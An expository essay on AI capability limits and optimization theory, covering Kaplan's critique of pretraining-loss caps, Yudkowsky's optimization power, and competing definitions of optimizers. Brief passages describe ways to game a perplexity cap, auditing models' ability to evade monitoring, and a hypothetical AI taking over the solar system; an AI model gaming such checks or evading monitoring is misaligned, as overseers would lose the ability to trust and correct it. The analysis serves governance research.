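In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Jared Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, welcomed the data and published the company's equivalent curve. Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks to using it as a limit, the first being that it ignores reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) gives Kaplan's figures for four OpenAI models. The capability scores come from Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks.

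| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

A cap at 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. In Jacobs and Wallach's terms, loss does not agree with another measure of the same construct. The index is also only a measure, and people chose its benchmarks. Still, a safety limit should depend on what finished models can do, and the index comes closer to that. Pachocki had already named advances outside pretraining as a challenge for the proposal, along with the difficulty of connecting perplexity to actionable evaluations. Yudkowsky, quoted by thezvi, remarked that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which point on the scale.

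The other two drawbacks Kaplan raises, summarized in 凤凰网's Chinese news report *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), concern how companies would react. A company could adjust its training so that the loss looks worse while the model is just as capable, and avoid the limit while giving up almost nothing. In an extreme example from Larsen and colleagues, a model never produces the letter Z. It gives zero probability to any word containing Z, so its perplexity on ordinary text is infinite, but it could still be extremely capable.

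The remaining drawback is that a cap on pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks carries a greater risk of models departing from what people intend. Anthropic has evidence that flawed reinforcement learning environments, the tasks and scoring rules it trains models on, contributed to some recent incidents. While avoiding the letter Z would falsify the perplexity reading, a shift to reinforcement learning would change the models themselves, and a company could make that shift while reporting its perplexity honestly.

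The effect of a cap is hard to forecast from past data. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, studied models whose parameters anyone can download. At a fixed perplexity, their capability scores rose about half as fast as those of the best such models overall. If that pattern held under a cap, the cap could at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov is unsure it would hold, especially if reinforcement learning and extra computing at the time of use became the only ways to improve. The estimate is based on developers who were free to improve their pretraining, much as the relationships central banks relied on in the 1970s were based on banks that had no monetary target to get around.

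Larsen and colleagues accept that companies could game a limit on perplexity, but they still support one as long as a reasonable third party judges compliance. They think it is harder to game than a promise to write a convincing safety case, because it involves a concrete number. Porter gives a similar explanation of why distrusted officials turn to numbers. Kaplan would also measure finished models' capabilities, their ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research, with outside auditors working inside the companies to verify the results.

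Larsen and colleagues suggest that the auditors go beyond arithmetic by reading the training algorithms and data, and by giving models some extra training to bring out abilities a company might have hidden. The auditors would easily catch the missing Z. But if a company began training its models to predict several words at once, their perplexity might get worse for a good technical reason, and Larsen and colleagues are not sure anyone could say whether this counted as gaming.

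## Optimization power as a quantity

In *Optimization*, Yudkowsky (2008) proposed measuring optimization power by how likely a random process would have been to do equally well. Like perplexity, the measure is calculated from probabilities, but he meant it for anything that steers events towards a goal, from a chess program to natural selection.

To find out, we list the possible outcomes, count the ones that rank at least as high as the outcome that came about, and divide by the length of the list. The negative base-2 logarithm of that fraction is the optimization power, in bits:

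$$\text{OP}(x) = -\log_2 \frac{\text{number of outcomes ranked at least as high as } x}{\text{number of all outcomes}}$$

If the outcomes aren't equally likely, the fraction becomes the probability, under the baseline, of doing at least as well as $x$.

Suppose a taxi can take eight routes to an airport, which the passenger ranks by speed. A driver choosing at random would be equally likely to take any of them. This driver takes the second fastest. Two of the eight routes are at least that fast, so the driver exerted $-\log_2(2/8) = 2$ bits of optimization power. Each additional bit halves the probability of doing at least as well by chance, and 20 bits corresponds to a probability of about one in a million. Bits add across independent tasks because the probabilities multiply.

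Yudkowsky's example is a Toyota Corolla, which has roughly $10^{29}$ atoms. The Corolla isn't optimal, since a better car is possible, but it is highly optimized because almost every other arrangement of those atoms would make a worse car or no car.

### Four numbers for one taxi ride

The same ride can score quite differently:

| Change to the calculation | Fraction | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2/8 | 2 |
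| Eight slower routes join the list | 2/16 | 3 |
| The baseline gives the two fastest routes a probability of one half | 1/2 | 1 |
| The ranking puts the chosen route seventh | 7/8 | 0.19 |

The list can get longer without any new roads. If the slowest route crosses a housing estate that has nine ways through, someone could count it as one route or as nine, and counting it as nine would lengthen the list from eight to sixteen. This wouldn't matter if we knew how often random drivers took each route, since the nine variants would share the single route's probability. But if we treat every route on the list as equally likely, the answer depends on how we count them.

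The baseline might be one half if drivers with no particular skill tend to follow the signs, and the signs often lead to the fast routes. It is hard to say what would have happened without the driver. An empty taxi would never reach the airport, which would make the driver's optimization power infinite, so we have to put something in the driver's place, such as a coin-tosser or an average cabbie. In the comments on *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, which mattmacdermott posted in 2023, one reader argued that finding the right default is essentially the whole problem. *Measuring Optimization Power* also describes people shifting the baseline without noticing, by giving little credit for solutions that seem obvious to a human. Yudkowsky thought this was one reason people in 2008 said that AI had made no progress.

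The last row applies if the driver wanted the highest fare and so preferred the slowest route. Reversing the ranking moves the second-best route to seventh place. Yudkowsky gives the example of a switch that determines whether the world survives. Forcing it into the right position takes one bit, and thermodynamics requires the release of some waste heat, perhaps as a single photon. One commenter asked whether another mind might care only about the photon and see a "photon maximiser" that hit the switch by accident, a description that the physics does not rule out.

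### Inferring what something wants

Yudkowsky knew that an observer often has to guess the ranking, and he held that a claim about what a mind wants and how powerful it is should shorten the description of what we observe by more than the claim itself adds. Suppose a coin lands in some random-looking sequence over 30 flips. A mind that wanted exactly that sequence would have exerted 30 bits of optimization power. But naming the sequence it wanted takes 30 bits, the same as listing the flips, so positing the mind explains nothing. If the next 30 flips repeated the sequence, the same 30 bits would describe both runs, and there would be something to explain.

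There must also be no better description that avoids goals. If a coin always lands heads, we gain nothing by adding that it wants to. Goals are useful when we can predict a narrow result but not the steps that lead to it. If a road is closed, for example, we still expect a taxi to reach the airport by another route. Yudkowsky connects this with the "intentional stance", the philosopher Daniel Dennett's term for predicting something by treating it as having beliefs and goals. Yudkowsky adds that a sufficiently powerful mind might predict a human brain as we predict a machine, without mentioning goals. Whether the conditions hold therefore depends partly on the observer's abilities.

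The economist Robin Hanson pointed out in the comments on Yudkowsky's essay that we can explain any behaviour as optimizing something unless we limit the preferences we consider. We could even call the baker who burned the flour optimal. Yudkowsky replied that the things we usefully call optimizers tend to keep the same preferences for longer than the time between our observations, and that those of the same kind often want similar things. In *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* (2008), he also gives a very low prior probability to complicated desires, such as a lottery wanting six particular numbers to win on a particular date.

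These assumptions are sensible for taxi drivers, because we have met many people and know roughly what they want. An observer has less experience with a new kind of AI system, so the inferred ranking will depend more on which goals the observer thought plausible beforehand.

Even with a ranking, a high score isn't automatically evidence of an optimizer. We need to know how probable the result would be with an optimizer as well as without one. Another commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power* imagined a case where any optimizer present would exert at least 100 bits of optimization power. A 10-bit result would then be evidence against an optimizer, even though the chance of doing that well without one is only 1 in 1,024.

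### Effort, wealth and intelligence

Tim Tyler, another commenter in 2008, pointed out that if we ignore time and resources, the best method is usually to try every option. Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, objected that a small target isn't necessarily hard to hit. A ball will roll to the lowest point of an enormous smooth bowl, while a larger target on flat ground may be practically impossible to find.

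One reader compared two tasks that each require a program to output ten million binary digits. In the first, all the digits must be the same. Only two outputs qualify, so success counts as 9,999,999 bits of optimization. In the second, the digits must form an MP3 file of a nice-sounding song. Far more outputs qualify, so success counts as fewer bits, even though writing the song is harder.

Yudkowsky answered that the first task seems easy because we see the pattern without noticing any effort. It would be the harder task for someone who could only guess at random and learn whether each guess was right. He distinguished between how difficult a problem feels, how much optimization power goes into solving it, and how much intelligence that takes. The programmers of Deep Blue, the computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess, did their work once, while the machine had to find good moves in every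 game. On this view, we should compare Kasparov's power with Deep Blue's, not with the programmers' effort.

The distinction is coherent, but it doesn't fully answer Legg. Yudkowsky had proposed the number of bits as a measure of a mind's power, but a very simple program can score as many bits as we like in a large enough bowl. Testing programs on many problems would help, but someone would have to choose the problems. As Wolpert and Macready (1997) proved in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, better performance on one class of problems always comes with worse performance on another.

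Hanson also asked how Yudkowsky's quantity differed from wealth and power, which let people achieve unlikely things too. Another commenter imagined a village idiot who has more optimization power than Einstein after learning the password to an enormous abandoned bank account. Yudkowsky accepted that optimization power includes such advantages. He defined it as the ability to shape the world, and intelligence as the efficient use of resources to do so, so a person who loses their limbs becomes less powerful but no less intelligent.

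Yudkowsky first suggested measuring intelligence by dividing the bits of optimization by the resources used. Hanson replied that this made little sense, and in *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* Yudkowsky conceded that it was "handwaving". He compared a mind that achieves 40 bits with a trillion computing operations to one that achieves 80 bits with two trillion. The ratio is the same, but the second mind is probably much better designed. Forty bits means roughly a one-in-a-trillion result, which a trillion blind guesses would be expected to produce about once. If each guess took one operation, the first mind would be no better than guessing. Doubling the number of guesses would add only one bit, while the second mind gained 40.

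Yudkowsky thought he might have to settle for a partial ordering of minds by intelligence. If one mind does better than another with the same resources, we can call it more intelligent, but if it uses more of one resource and less of another, it may be impossible to rank them.

### From ranks to utilities

A ranking doesn't show how much better one outcome is than another. In *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, mattmacdermott wanted the second-best of three outcomes to count for more when it is almost as good as the best than when it is barely better than the worst. That requires a utility function, which gives each outcome a number. The zero and unit of these numbers are arbitrary, as they are in Celsius and Fahrenheit, so a good measure of optimization shouldn't change if someone doubles every utility or adds 100 to each one.

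One proposal was to measure each outcome's utility from that of the worst outcome, then calculate what share of the expected total comes from outcomes at least as good as the one achieved. If three equally likely outcomes have utilities 0, 5 and 10, the best supplies 10 of the 15 points, or two thirds, so achieving it is worth about 0.58 bits. Adding a fourth outcome with utility −1,000 and zero probability raises that score to about 1.58 bits, because the best outcome now supplies 1,010 of 3,015 points. A system's measured optimization power can therefore change when an outcome it could never have caused is added to the list.

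A second approach came from John Wentworth, who had shown that maximizing expected utility is mathematically equivalent to minimizing the length of a certain description. That length is measured in bits, but each extra bit is just an extra unit of utility, so doubling every utility doubles the number of bits.

By August 2023 the search had produced an impossibility result. It concerns a score for an action, given a baseline and a utility function, and six conditions that the score should meet:

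1. It changes smoothly as the probabilities and utilities change.
2. It stays the same if someone multiplies every utility by a positive number.
3. It stays the same if someone adds a constant to every utility.
4. It is zero if the action leaves expected utility where the baseline had it.
5. It is higher for an action with higher expected utility.
6. The score for a gamble between two actions is the average of their scores, weighted by their probabilities.

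An informal seventh condition was that the measure be interesting and not weird. The only measures that satisfy the first six conditions are expected utility with a new zero and unit, which is not very interesting.

The proof is fairly short. By the sixth condition, an action's score is an average of scores for the individual outcomes. By the fifth, averaging those scores must put all gambles in the same order as expected utility does. A theorem by von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern implies that two sets of numbers can only do this if they differ by no more than a zero and a unit, so the outcome scores are the utilities in disguise. The fourth condition fixes the zero. One formula that meets all six is

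$$\text{OP} = \frac{E_{\text{action}}[u] - E_{\text{baseline}}[u]}{u(x_1) - u(x_2)}$$

where $x_1$ is some outcome better than $x_2$. If an action raises expected utility from 40 to 70 and the two reference outcomes are 60 apart, the score is 0.5. Somebody still has to pick the reference outcomes, and the rarity of the result, which was the original idea, has disappeared.

Yudkowsky's measure retains rarity but violates the fifth condition. Suppose three outcomes are equally likely under the baseline and have utilities 0, 3 and 4. An action that guarantees the middle outcome scores 0.58 bits. An action that gives an even chance of the best and the worst scores 0.79 bits on average, although its expected utility is lower (2 rather than 3).

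Scott Garrabrant, who co-wrote the classification of Goodhart effects, suggested dropping the sixth condition. His measure finds the smallest change to the baseline probabilities that would do at least as well as the action did, and doesn't count any change beyond that. By this measure, raising the chance of success from 50 to 100 percent counts for more than twice as much as raising it from 50 to 75.

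It isn't obvious that we should want the fifth condition anyway. Getting away with an armed robbery may be harder than getting a menial job, yet bring in less money. The robbery might deserve the higher score if optimization power is about how hard a result is to achieve, but the job deserves it if optimization power is about how well someone serves their own goals. The conditions fit the second reading better, while the original measure was closer to the first.

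Others would keep the ranking of outcomes but drop utilities. *Some Problems with Ordinal Optimization Frame* (2024) argues that this leaves too many comparisons open. A ranking can't determine whether an even chance of the best or third-best outcome is better than a certainty of the second best. It also doesn't determine when to judge the outcome, so a system that makes things worse for a year and then much better has done badly or well depending on the date chosen.

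### Power and pressure without the details

People often use the term without specifying any of this. In Open Philanthropy's *10 27 2013 conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), a speaker asks how much extra optimization power it would take to reach a friendly AI once people had "put in" enough to build a general one. The speaker treats optimization power as something to spend, like labour or money. Yudkowsky defines it as a property of the result, and we can't calculate it without knowing which designs were possible and how likely each was by default.

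"Optimization pressure" often means something closer to effort. A commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power* suggested using "power" for the effect on the world and "pressure" for the work of searching, such as the number of training rounds times the resources each one uses. This convention would be useful because we can count training rounds without a baseline. But more rounds need not produce more bits of optimization power, so a warning that "more pressure" will break a proxy is hard to check until we know which one it means.

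The reward-model experiments by Gao and colleagues provide a complete specification. The baseline was the language model's normal output, and the proxy ranked the answers. Keeping the best of 150 answers therefore exerts about 7 bits of optimization by the proxy's ranking, and keeping the best of 60,000 exerts about 16.

Without these details, optimization power can easily be mistaken for a measure of danger. How much harm a system does depends on what happens to things its own ranking may leave out. *Optimization* says that the notion of a powerful optimization process is necessary and sufficient for discussing an AI that could harm or benefit humanity on a global scale. Yet an AI that only wants a certain coin not to land heads can exert at most about one bit of optimization power, even if it vaporizes the coin and then takes over the solar system to make sure. A system can also exert a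 lot of optimization power and pose little danger. *How to measure optimisation power* (2012) describes a solution ten thousand bits harder to find than the human one but only slightly better, and says that an AI that finds it is nothing to fear.

We can sometimes compare optimization power without assigning it a number. If two drivers both want speed, and one takes the second-fastest route while the other takes the fourth-fastest, the first has at least as many bits under any baseline, because every route at least as fast as the second-fastest is also at least as fast as the fourth-fastest. The size of the gap does depend on the baseline, so we can't conclude that one driver is twice as powerful. *What is optimization power, formally?* (2014) similarly objects that the definition can't be used to identify the pace of AI development.

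If the drivers want different things, even their ranking depends on the baseline. Suppose one wants speed and takes the second-fastest route, while the other wants a high fare and takes the second-slowest. With eight equally likely routes, both exert 2 bits of optimization power. If drivers take one of the two fastest routes half the time by default and one of the two slowest a tenth of the time, the first exerts 1 bit and the second about 3.3. If the fast routes are the rare ones, the ranking reverses. An AI system and the people it might oppose usually want different things too, so whoever chooses the baseline can decide which side counts as more powerful.

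## What makes a system an optimizer

A taxi driver can have optimization power by Yudkowsky's measure, but so can the taxi, since the passenger would not have reached the airport without it. So the measure doesn't determine which things are optimizers. Researchers have tested definitions on a ball rolling into a valley, a bottle cap, a thermostat, a liver, a tree, gradient descent, a chess program and an image classifier. Most people would say that the chess program is an optimizer and the bottle cap isn't, but it is hard to find a rule that separates them and gives sensible answers in the other cases.

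### Good results are not enough

One simple rule is that a system optimizes an objective if the objective reaches much higher values than it would if the system didn't exist or did something random. *Bottle Caps Aren't Optimisers* (Filan, 2018) gives two counterexamples, one of which is a bottle cap. The cap keeps in water that would otherwise evaporate or spill, so by this rule the cap is an optimizer. Filan thinks it is just a rigid object that somebody designed to keep water in. Yudkowsky's version can exclude the cap, because describing its shape is simpler than crediting it with a goal.

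That helps less with the liver, whose workings are complicated. Without a liver Filan could not earn money, and it is hard to think of anything else his liver could do to make him much richer. By the simple rule, the liver is therefore optimizing Filan's bank balance. One reader suggested describing such things only as products of an optimizer with a relevant goal. Filan replied that the Earth's crust would then seem to be the product of something that optimizes the number of Holiday Inns.

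The rule can also exclude real optimizers. In *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization* (2024), Filan imagines playing Go well while the Go master Shin Jinseo stands behind, ready to take over if Filan plays badly or dies. Filan's side would be more likely to win without Filan, yet Filan is plainly trying to win. One reader replied that anyone who only wanted their side to win would let Shin play, so Filan must want something else, such as to win personally. But Filan doesn't know that Shin is there, and the reader admitted that the reply handles such mistakes badly.

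Filan would prefer a definition based on a system's internal workings, so that people could check a program's code before running something dangerous. Gradient descent would qualify because anyone reading the algorithm can see that each step should improve the score a little. In a later review of the bottle cap essay, Filan knew of no definition that did this in general.

### Recovering from disturbances

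*The ground of optimization* (Flint, 2020) defines an optimizing system as one that tends to end up in a small set of target configurations from anywhere in a larger set, called the basin of attraction. It still does so if something disturbs it on the way.

Flint's main example is a program that finds the square root of two by using gradient descent to minimize $(x^2 - 2)^2$. Starting from 1, the estimate rises towards 1.414. If someone overwrites it with 3 while the program is running with a step size of 0.001, the next estimate is 2.916, and later estimates return to 1.414. Most programs would crash or give a wrong answer after such tampering. The basin doesn't include every number, although Flint allows any number as a starting point. Overwriting the estimate with −1 would send it to −1.414, whose square is also 2, and overwriting it with 100 would make it grow without limit.

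A ball in a valley is an optimizing system too, though a weak one. It still reaches the bottom after a push, but a fence would stop it. Adding a robot that moves the ball to the bottom makes the system more robust, because the robot can lift the ball over fences. The robot also makes the system more dualistic, meaning we can distinguish the part that optimizes from the part it acts on. The system also becomes retargetable, because a tiny change to the robot's memory could make it carry the ball to the top of the hill instead. Without the robot, no such tiny change would redirect the ball.

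A tree is robust but not dualistic. Flint points out that it can sprout a new trunk after someone cuts it down at the base. Its DNA is not a separate optimizer, because DNA can do nothing without the rest of the cell, and damaging it in a few cells hardly affects the tree's growth. The tree is also harder to retarget than the robot, since changing the shape of its leaves would mean editing the DNA in every cell.

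Flint's definition therefore leaves out the chooser, one of the four things an optimization claim needs. The possible configurations are the options, the target set is a crude ranking, and the basin is the closest thing to a baseline. Under this definition, asking whether the liver is an optimizer is like asking whether the planet or the star does the orbiting. A person trying to earn money forms an optimizing system together with the economy, but Flint doesn't expect every question about the system's parts to have an answer.

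The bottle cap doesn't qualify, because water that escapes has no tendency to go back in. Flint also excludes a network that recognizes faces in a single pass. If someone changes a number halfway through the network's calculation, the change carries through to the answer because no later step corrects it.

Whether a system counts as an optimizer depends on which configurations we group together as its target. A tree that loses a branch will never grow into the exact shape it would otherwise have had, so it recovers only if the target includes any full-grown tree. Flint denies that billiard balls bouncing around a table are an optimizing system, because moving one changes where they all stop. But if the target includes every arrangement in which the balls are at rest, they reach it even if we nudge them along the way.

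A review posted under Flint's essay objects that mathematicians already study such targets under the name "attractors". The reviewer thinks the definition leaves out learning, which is what makes AI distinctive. An agent can steer many different worlds towards a goal without knowing in advance which one it is in. If we ignore learning, "optimization risks" also include pandemics and runaway global warming, which call for quite different remedies. *Defining optimization*, a page from the research group Dovetail, accepts that attractors are optimizers but treats agents as the more interesting kind.

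### Selection and control

In *Selection vs Control*, Abram Demski (2019) argues that people use "optimizer" for two different things. A selection process tries out options, compares how good they are and keeps one. Gradient descent works roughly like this on a network's parameters. A control process acts in the world and can't go back to try something else. A heat-seeking missile, for example, can adjust its course but gets only one flight.

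Optimization power is easier to measure for selection than for control. A selection program specifies both the options and the scoring function, so we can compare its result with a random pick. For a controller, as for the taxi driver, we have to imagine what else could have happened and often guess the goal.

On this account, the bottle cap is neither kind of optimizer, because it has no meaningful way to sense or act. A thermostat is a simple controller, and a tree resembles a very complex thermostat. A chess program performs selection when it compares many moves on an internal board, and control when it plays one in the real game. Good selection doesn't guarantee good control, since a program that had the rules slightly wrong could find the best move on its internal board every time and still lose.

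The best-known definition in work on mesa-optimizers (trained models that themselves search for high-scoring options) covers only selection. Demski isn't convinced this is the right choice, because it leaves out trees and perhaps guided missiles, which may calculate their course from formulas without comparing alternatives. A controller with no internal search might also be badly misaligned, though not by explicitly planning to turn against people later.

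The distinction between selection and control is not always clear. Someone choosing between slot machines can go back to any machine, as in selection, but pays for every attempt, as in control. Demski suggests that selection and control may be two ways to analyse a system, not two kinds of system. We can look inside gradient descent and see it comparing parameter settings, or ask from outside how well the one network it produces will do in the world.

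### The intentional stance

Dennett, whose approach Yudkowsky drew on, asks when attributing goals to something helps us predict it. *Intentional Systems* (Dennett, 1971) considers a chess computer too complicated for its opponent to predict from its circuits or program. The opponent's best hope is to take the intentional stance and work out which move would be most rational for a player who wants to win. Someone repairing the computer would instead take the physical stance and look at its circuits, while someone redesigning it would take the design stance and look at what each part is for.

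If prediction were enough, a lectern would also qualify. We could correctly predict that it will stay put by saying that it believes it is at the centre of the civilized world and wants to stay there. Dennett (1981) replies in *True Believers* that we already knew what the lectern would do and made up the beliefs to fit. The intentional stance does help a little with plants. Where late spring storms are common, for example, a grower should choose apple trees that are "cautious about concluding that it is spring".

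Filan objects that a program shouldn't stop being an optimizer once we have its code and can calculate what it will do. Dennett had considered a similar objection from the philosopher Robert Nozick, who imagined Martians so good at physics that they could predict people without thinking about beliefs or goals. They might foresee every finger movement of a stockbroker who orders 500 shares by phone. According to Dennett, they would still miss something real if they didn't notice that countless other movements would have placed the same order. We can choose whether to adopt the stance, but whether it works is objective.

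This brings Dennett's view closer to Flint's. An engineer can calculate each step of the square-root program, but many different starting points still lead to the same answer.

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turn the intentional stance into a calculation. They compare two explanations of a system's behaviour. A "device" follows rules that connect inputs to outputs, while an "agent" pursues a goal, perhaps with some mistakes. If both explanations start out equally likely, then

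$$P(\text{agent} \mid \text{behaviour}) = \frac{M_g}{M_d + M_g}$$

where $M_g$ is the probability of the behaviour averaged over possible agents and $M_d$ is the same for devices. They tried this on a triangle moving around a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. When it went straight to one balloon, its path was over 900 times more probable for an agent than for a device. When it ran in circles, its path was more than 200 million times more probable for a device.

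In another path, the triangle headed for one balloon and then turned towards a different one. Observers who allowed for agents changing their goals would be almost certain that the triangle was an agent, while those who didn't would be almost certain it was a device. The result also depends on which goals are listed as possible. A triangle that turned whenever it met a wall counted as a device, but the only goals on the list were reaching the balloons, so the calculation did not include avoiding walls as a possible goal.

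MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, measure how much a goal helps with prediction instead of sorting systems into agents and devices. Suppose a mouse can go left or right and moves towards some cheese 80 percent of the time. The best prediction based on wanting cheese gives probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 to the two directions, and the mouse's score is the improvement over tossing a coin:

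$$0.8 \ln 0.8 + 0.2 \ln 0.2 - \ln 0.5 \approx 0.19$$

A mouse that always reaches the cheese and a mouse that always runs away from it both score 0.69. MacDermott and colleagues accept this because the score measures how unlikely the behaviour is to be accidental, though they note that a minus sign could mark the mouse that avoids cheese.

The same movements may fit many goals. The mouse might want this piece of cheese, any food at all, or something to save for later. In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) conclude that a score like this describes how well a formal model fits a system and isn't an objective measure of goal-directedness. An experimenter could rule out some goals, for instance by replacing the cheese with bread, but someone would have to think of those goals first.

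### Drawing the boundary

All of these definitions require us to decide where the system begins and ends. *The role of the observer in goal-directed behavior* (2017) compares observers to tailors who make agents by choosing where to cut. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) argues that the boundary is one of four choices an observer has to make. The other three are what counts as causing an action, meaningfully pursuing a goal, and adapting to circumstances. Without a standard for which goals are meaningful, even a broken thermostat that always gives the same output would count as succeeding at some goal.

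Abel and colleagues call these choices arbitrary, which seems too strong. Suppose an observer chooses to ask whether a room will return to 20 degrees after someone opens a window. The answer will depend on whether the thermostat works, whoever is watching.

Physics also gives us a reason to draw a boundary. Flint describes optimizing systems as physically closed, but Daniel C (2025), in *Algorithmic thermodynamics and three types of optimization*, points out that the fundamental laws are reversible, so different states of a closed system can never merge into one. Only part of such a system can converge on a target. When balls from different places settle at the bottom of a valley, their positions converge, but the heat they leave in the ground and air still depends on where they started.

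The information lost about the part of the world being optimized must leave as waste heat or end up in the optimizer's memory, unless the optimizer already had a copy. Daniel C argues that the capacity to optimize is therefore objective. An imaginary demon that sorts gas molecules by recording where each one came from can continue only while it has free memory, and our beliefs about the demon don't change how much it has. But this doesn't determine which part of the world we should treat as the thing being optimized.

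*Toward a Physical Theory of Intelligence* (2026) tries to use physics to set an agent's boundary by choosing, from the boundaries that meet certain conditions, the one that wastes the fewest physical resources. Finding an agent is then itself an optimization problem, with an objective that somebody chose. *A Matter of Time* (Amahury J., 2026) defines goal-directedness in terms of a system maintaining its own viability. A tree seems to fit this definition, but an ordinary thermostat seems not to, because it does nothing to keep itself working.

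*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) avoids drawing a line between optimizers and other systems by defining an optimizer as a mathematical operation. The operation takes a starting distribution of outcomes and a target function, and shifts probability towards outcomes that score highly. This definition is convenient for proving theorems about bad targets, but it can't help us decide whether a particular machine is an optimizer, because we have to specify the target function before we can apply it.

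### The eight cases compared

Filan, Flint, Demski and Dennett each judged only some of the eight cases, so several verdicts in the table come from applying a definition to a case its author didn't discuss.

| Case | Better results than without it | Flint's optimizing system | Selection or control | Intentional stance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball in a valley | Yes | Yes, weakly | Neither | No, physics works better |
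| Bottle cap | Yes | No | Neither | No |
| Thermostat | Yes | Yes, with the room | Control | Borderline |
| Liver | Yes, even for money | No clear answer for a part | Control of blood chemistry, not of money | Not for money |
| Tree | Yes | Yes | Control | To some extent |
| Gradient descent | Yes | Yes, with the computer | Selection | Yes, for where it ends up |
| Chess program | Usually | Yes, against weaker players | Both | Yes |
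| Image classifier | Yes | No | Neither | Probably |

The image classifier is the most relevant case for AI. Orseau and colleagues discuss a similar network in the Go program AlphaGo. This network can play well by reacting to each position without searching ahead. Describing it mechanically would take a huge list of numbers, but "it wants to win" is short and predicts a lot. By the same reasoning, "it tries to name what is in the picture" is a useful description of an image classifier.

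The Go network can also be part of an optimizing system in Flint's sense, even though it works in a single pass. Each move changes the board it receives next, so if someone shifts a stone, the network can respond and still steer towards a win. An image classifier's labels normally have no effect on the next picture. A language model's words become part of its next input, but after pretraining alone it has little tendency to return to one target, since different openings lead to different texts. Whether a network belongs to an optimizing system can therefore depend on what people connect it to.

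The definitions also differ in how much they leave to the observer:

| Definition | Who draws the boundary | Where the target comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Better results than without it | The observer, by choosing what to imagine away | The observer assigns it |
| Flint's optimizing system | The observer, by choosing a region and grouping its configurations | The observer finds it by seeing where the system settles |
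| Selection | The observer, guided by where the comparing happens | The observer finds it in the scoring function |
| Control | The observer, by separating the controller from its surroundings | The observer usually infers it from behaviour |
| Intentional stance | The observer, before making any predictions | The observer infers it from the goals under consideration |
| *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* | Nobody, since the optimizer is a mathematical operation | Whoever applies the operation assigns it |

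## Whether natural selection optimizes organisms

Biologists use natural selection to explain traits that help organisms survive, such as a tree's ability to sprout again after being cut down. Organisms vary, some variants leave more offspring than others, and offspring tend to resemble their parents, so the more successful variants become common. Yudkowsky arrived at his general notion of an optimization process partly by thinking about natural selection, but biologists disagree about whether it optimizes anything. In *Natural selection and the maximization of fitness*, Birch quotes a textbook: "Individuals should be designed by natural selection to maximize their fitness". (An organism's fitness is roughly the number of offspring it can expect to leave.) Birch also quotes the geneticist A. W. F. Edwards, who considers comparisons with climbing a hill "too crude" for the complexities of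 inheritance.

The disagreement is partly about how much of an organism natural selection explains, and partly about whether selection can maximize anything, given the mathematics of inheritance.

### The spandrels of San Marco

The central dome of St Mark's Cathedral in Venice rests on rounded arches. Where two arches meet at right angles, they leave a tapering triangular space called a spandrel. Each of the four spandrels contains a mosaic of an evangelist above a man pouring water from a pitcher. Gould and Lewontin (1979), in *The Spandrels of San Marco and the Panglossian Paradigm*, point out that a dome on rounded arches has to have spandrels, and that the mosaicists decorated spaces that were already there. The figures fit so well that a visitor might wrongly think the architect made the spaces for them.

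Gould and Lewontin criticized a common approach in biology that they called the adaptationist programme, in which a researcher divides an organism into traits and explains each trait as the best design for some purpose. If a trait isn't ideal, the researcher calls it a compromise that makes the whole organism as good as possible. Even the division into traits can mislead. The human chin, for example, may not need a purpose of its own, because it results from how two growing regions of the jaw interact.

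Gould and Lewontin's most serious charge was that adaptationists replaced each failed adaptive explanation with another. In one experiment, the biologist David Barash placed a stuffed male bluebird near two nests while the resident males were out looking for food. Before there were eggs, the returning males attacked the model and were also aggressive towards their mates. On two later visits, after the eggs were laid, they were much less aggressive. Barash concluded that males guard against rivals while a rival could still father the chicks. But the same males had seen the same model three times, so they might simply have learned that it was a dummy. Barash could have checked this by showing the model to other males for the first time after the eggs were laid.

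Another team repeated the experiment with a related species and found no aggression by males towards their mates. The team suggested that replacement mates might be scarcer in this species, so a male that drove his mate away might not find another. They wrote that both results were consistent with evolutionary theory. Gould and Lewontin asked what use a theory was if no careful study could count against it. Their complaint resembles the earlier point that any decision is optimal for some objective, because a biologist who can add new trade-offs after seeing the results can describe any organism as optimal.

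Gould and Lewontin wanted biologists to take other explanations seriously, including:

- **Drift.** Gene frequencies also change by chance. A new mutation that improves an organism's reproduction by 1 percent has only about a 2 percent chance of becoming established. Otherwise it disappears, usually while it is still rare.
- **By-products.** *Tyrannosaurus* may have had small front legs because of changes in growth that enlarged its head and hind legs. It may have used the front legs to help itself stand up, but this wouldn't explain why they shrank.
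- **Constraints.** People are poorly designed for walking upright because so much of the human body plan evolved in animals that walked on four legs.

Selection can also operate without making a population better adapted. Lewontin gives the example of a mutation that doubles the number of eggs an animal lays. The mutation spreads, but if the food supports only as many adults as before, the extra young die. If predators then switch to eating the more plentiful young, the population may shrink, although selection favours the mutation throughout.

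Gould and Lewontin agreed with Darwin that selection was the most important mechanism of evolution. In a later interview, *The Pattern of Life's History*, Gould described their target as the idea that selection is effectively responsible for everything about the form of organisms.

### Learning from a wrong prediction

The biologists Geoff Parker and John Maynard Smith replied in 1990 that researchers use optimality models to test ideas about the constraints on an organism, not to show that nature is optimal.

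Suppose a bird lays $n$ eggs, and each chick survives with probability $1 - 0.1n$, because a larger brood has less food per chick. The expected number of survivors is $n(1 - 0.1n)$, which is highest at five eggs. If the birds lay four, the model is wrong. One possible reason is that each egg weakens the mother and reduces her expected number of surviving chicks next year by 0.2. After subtracting this loss, four eggs yield 1.6 expected survivors, while three or five yield only 1.5.

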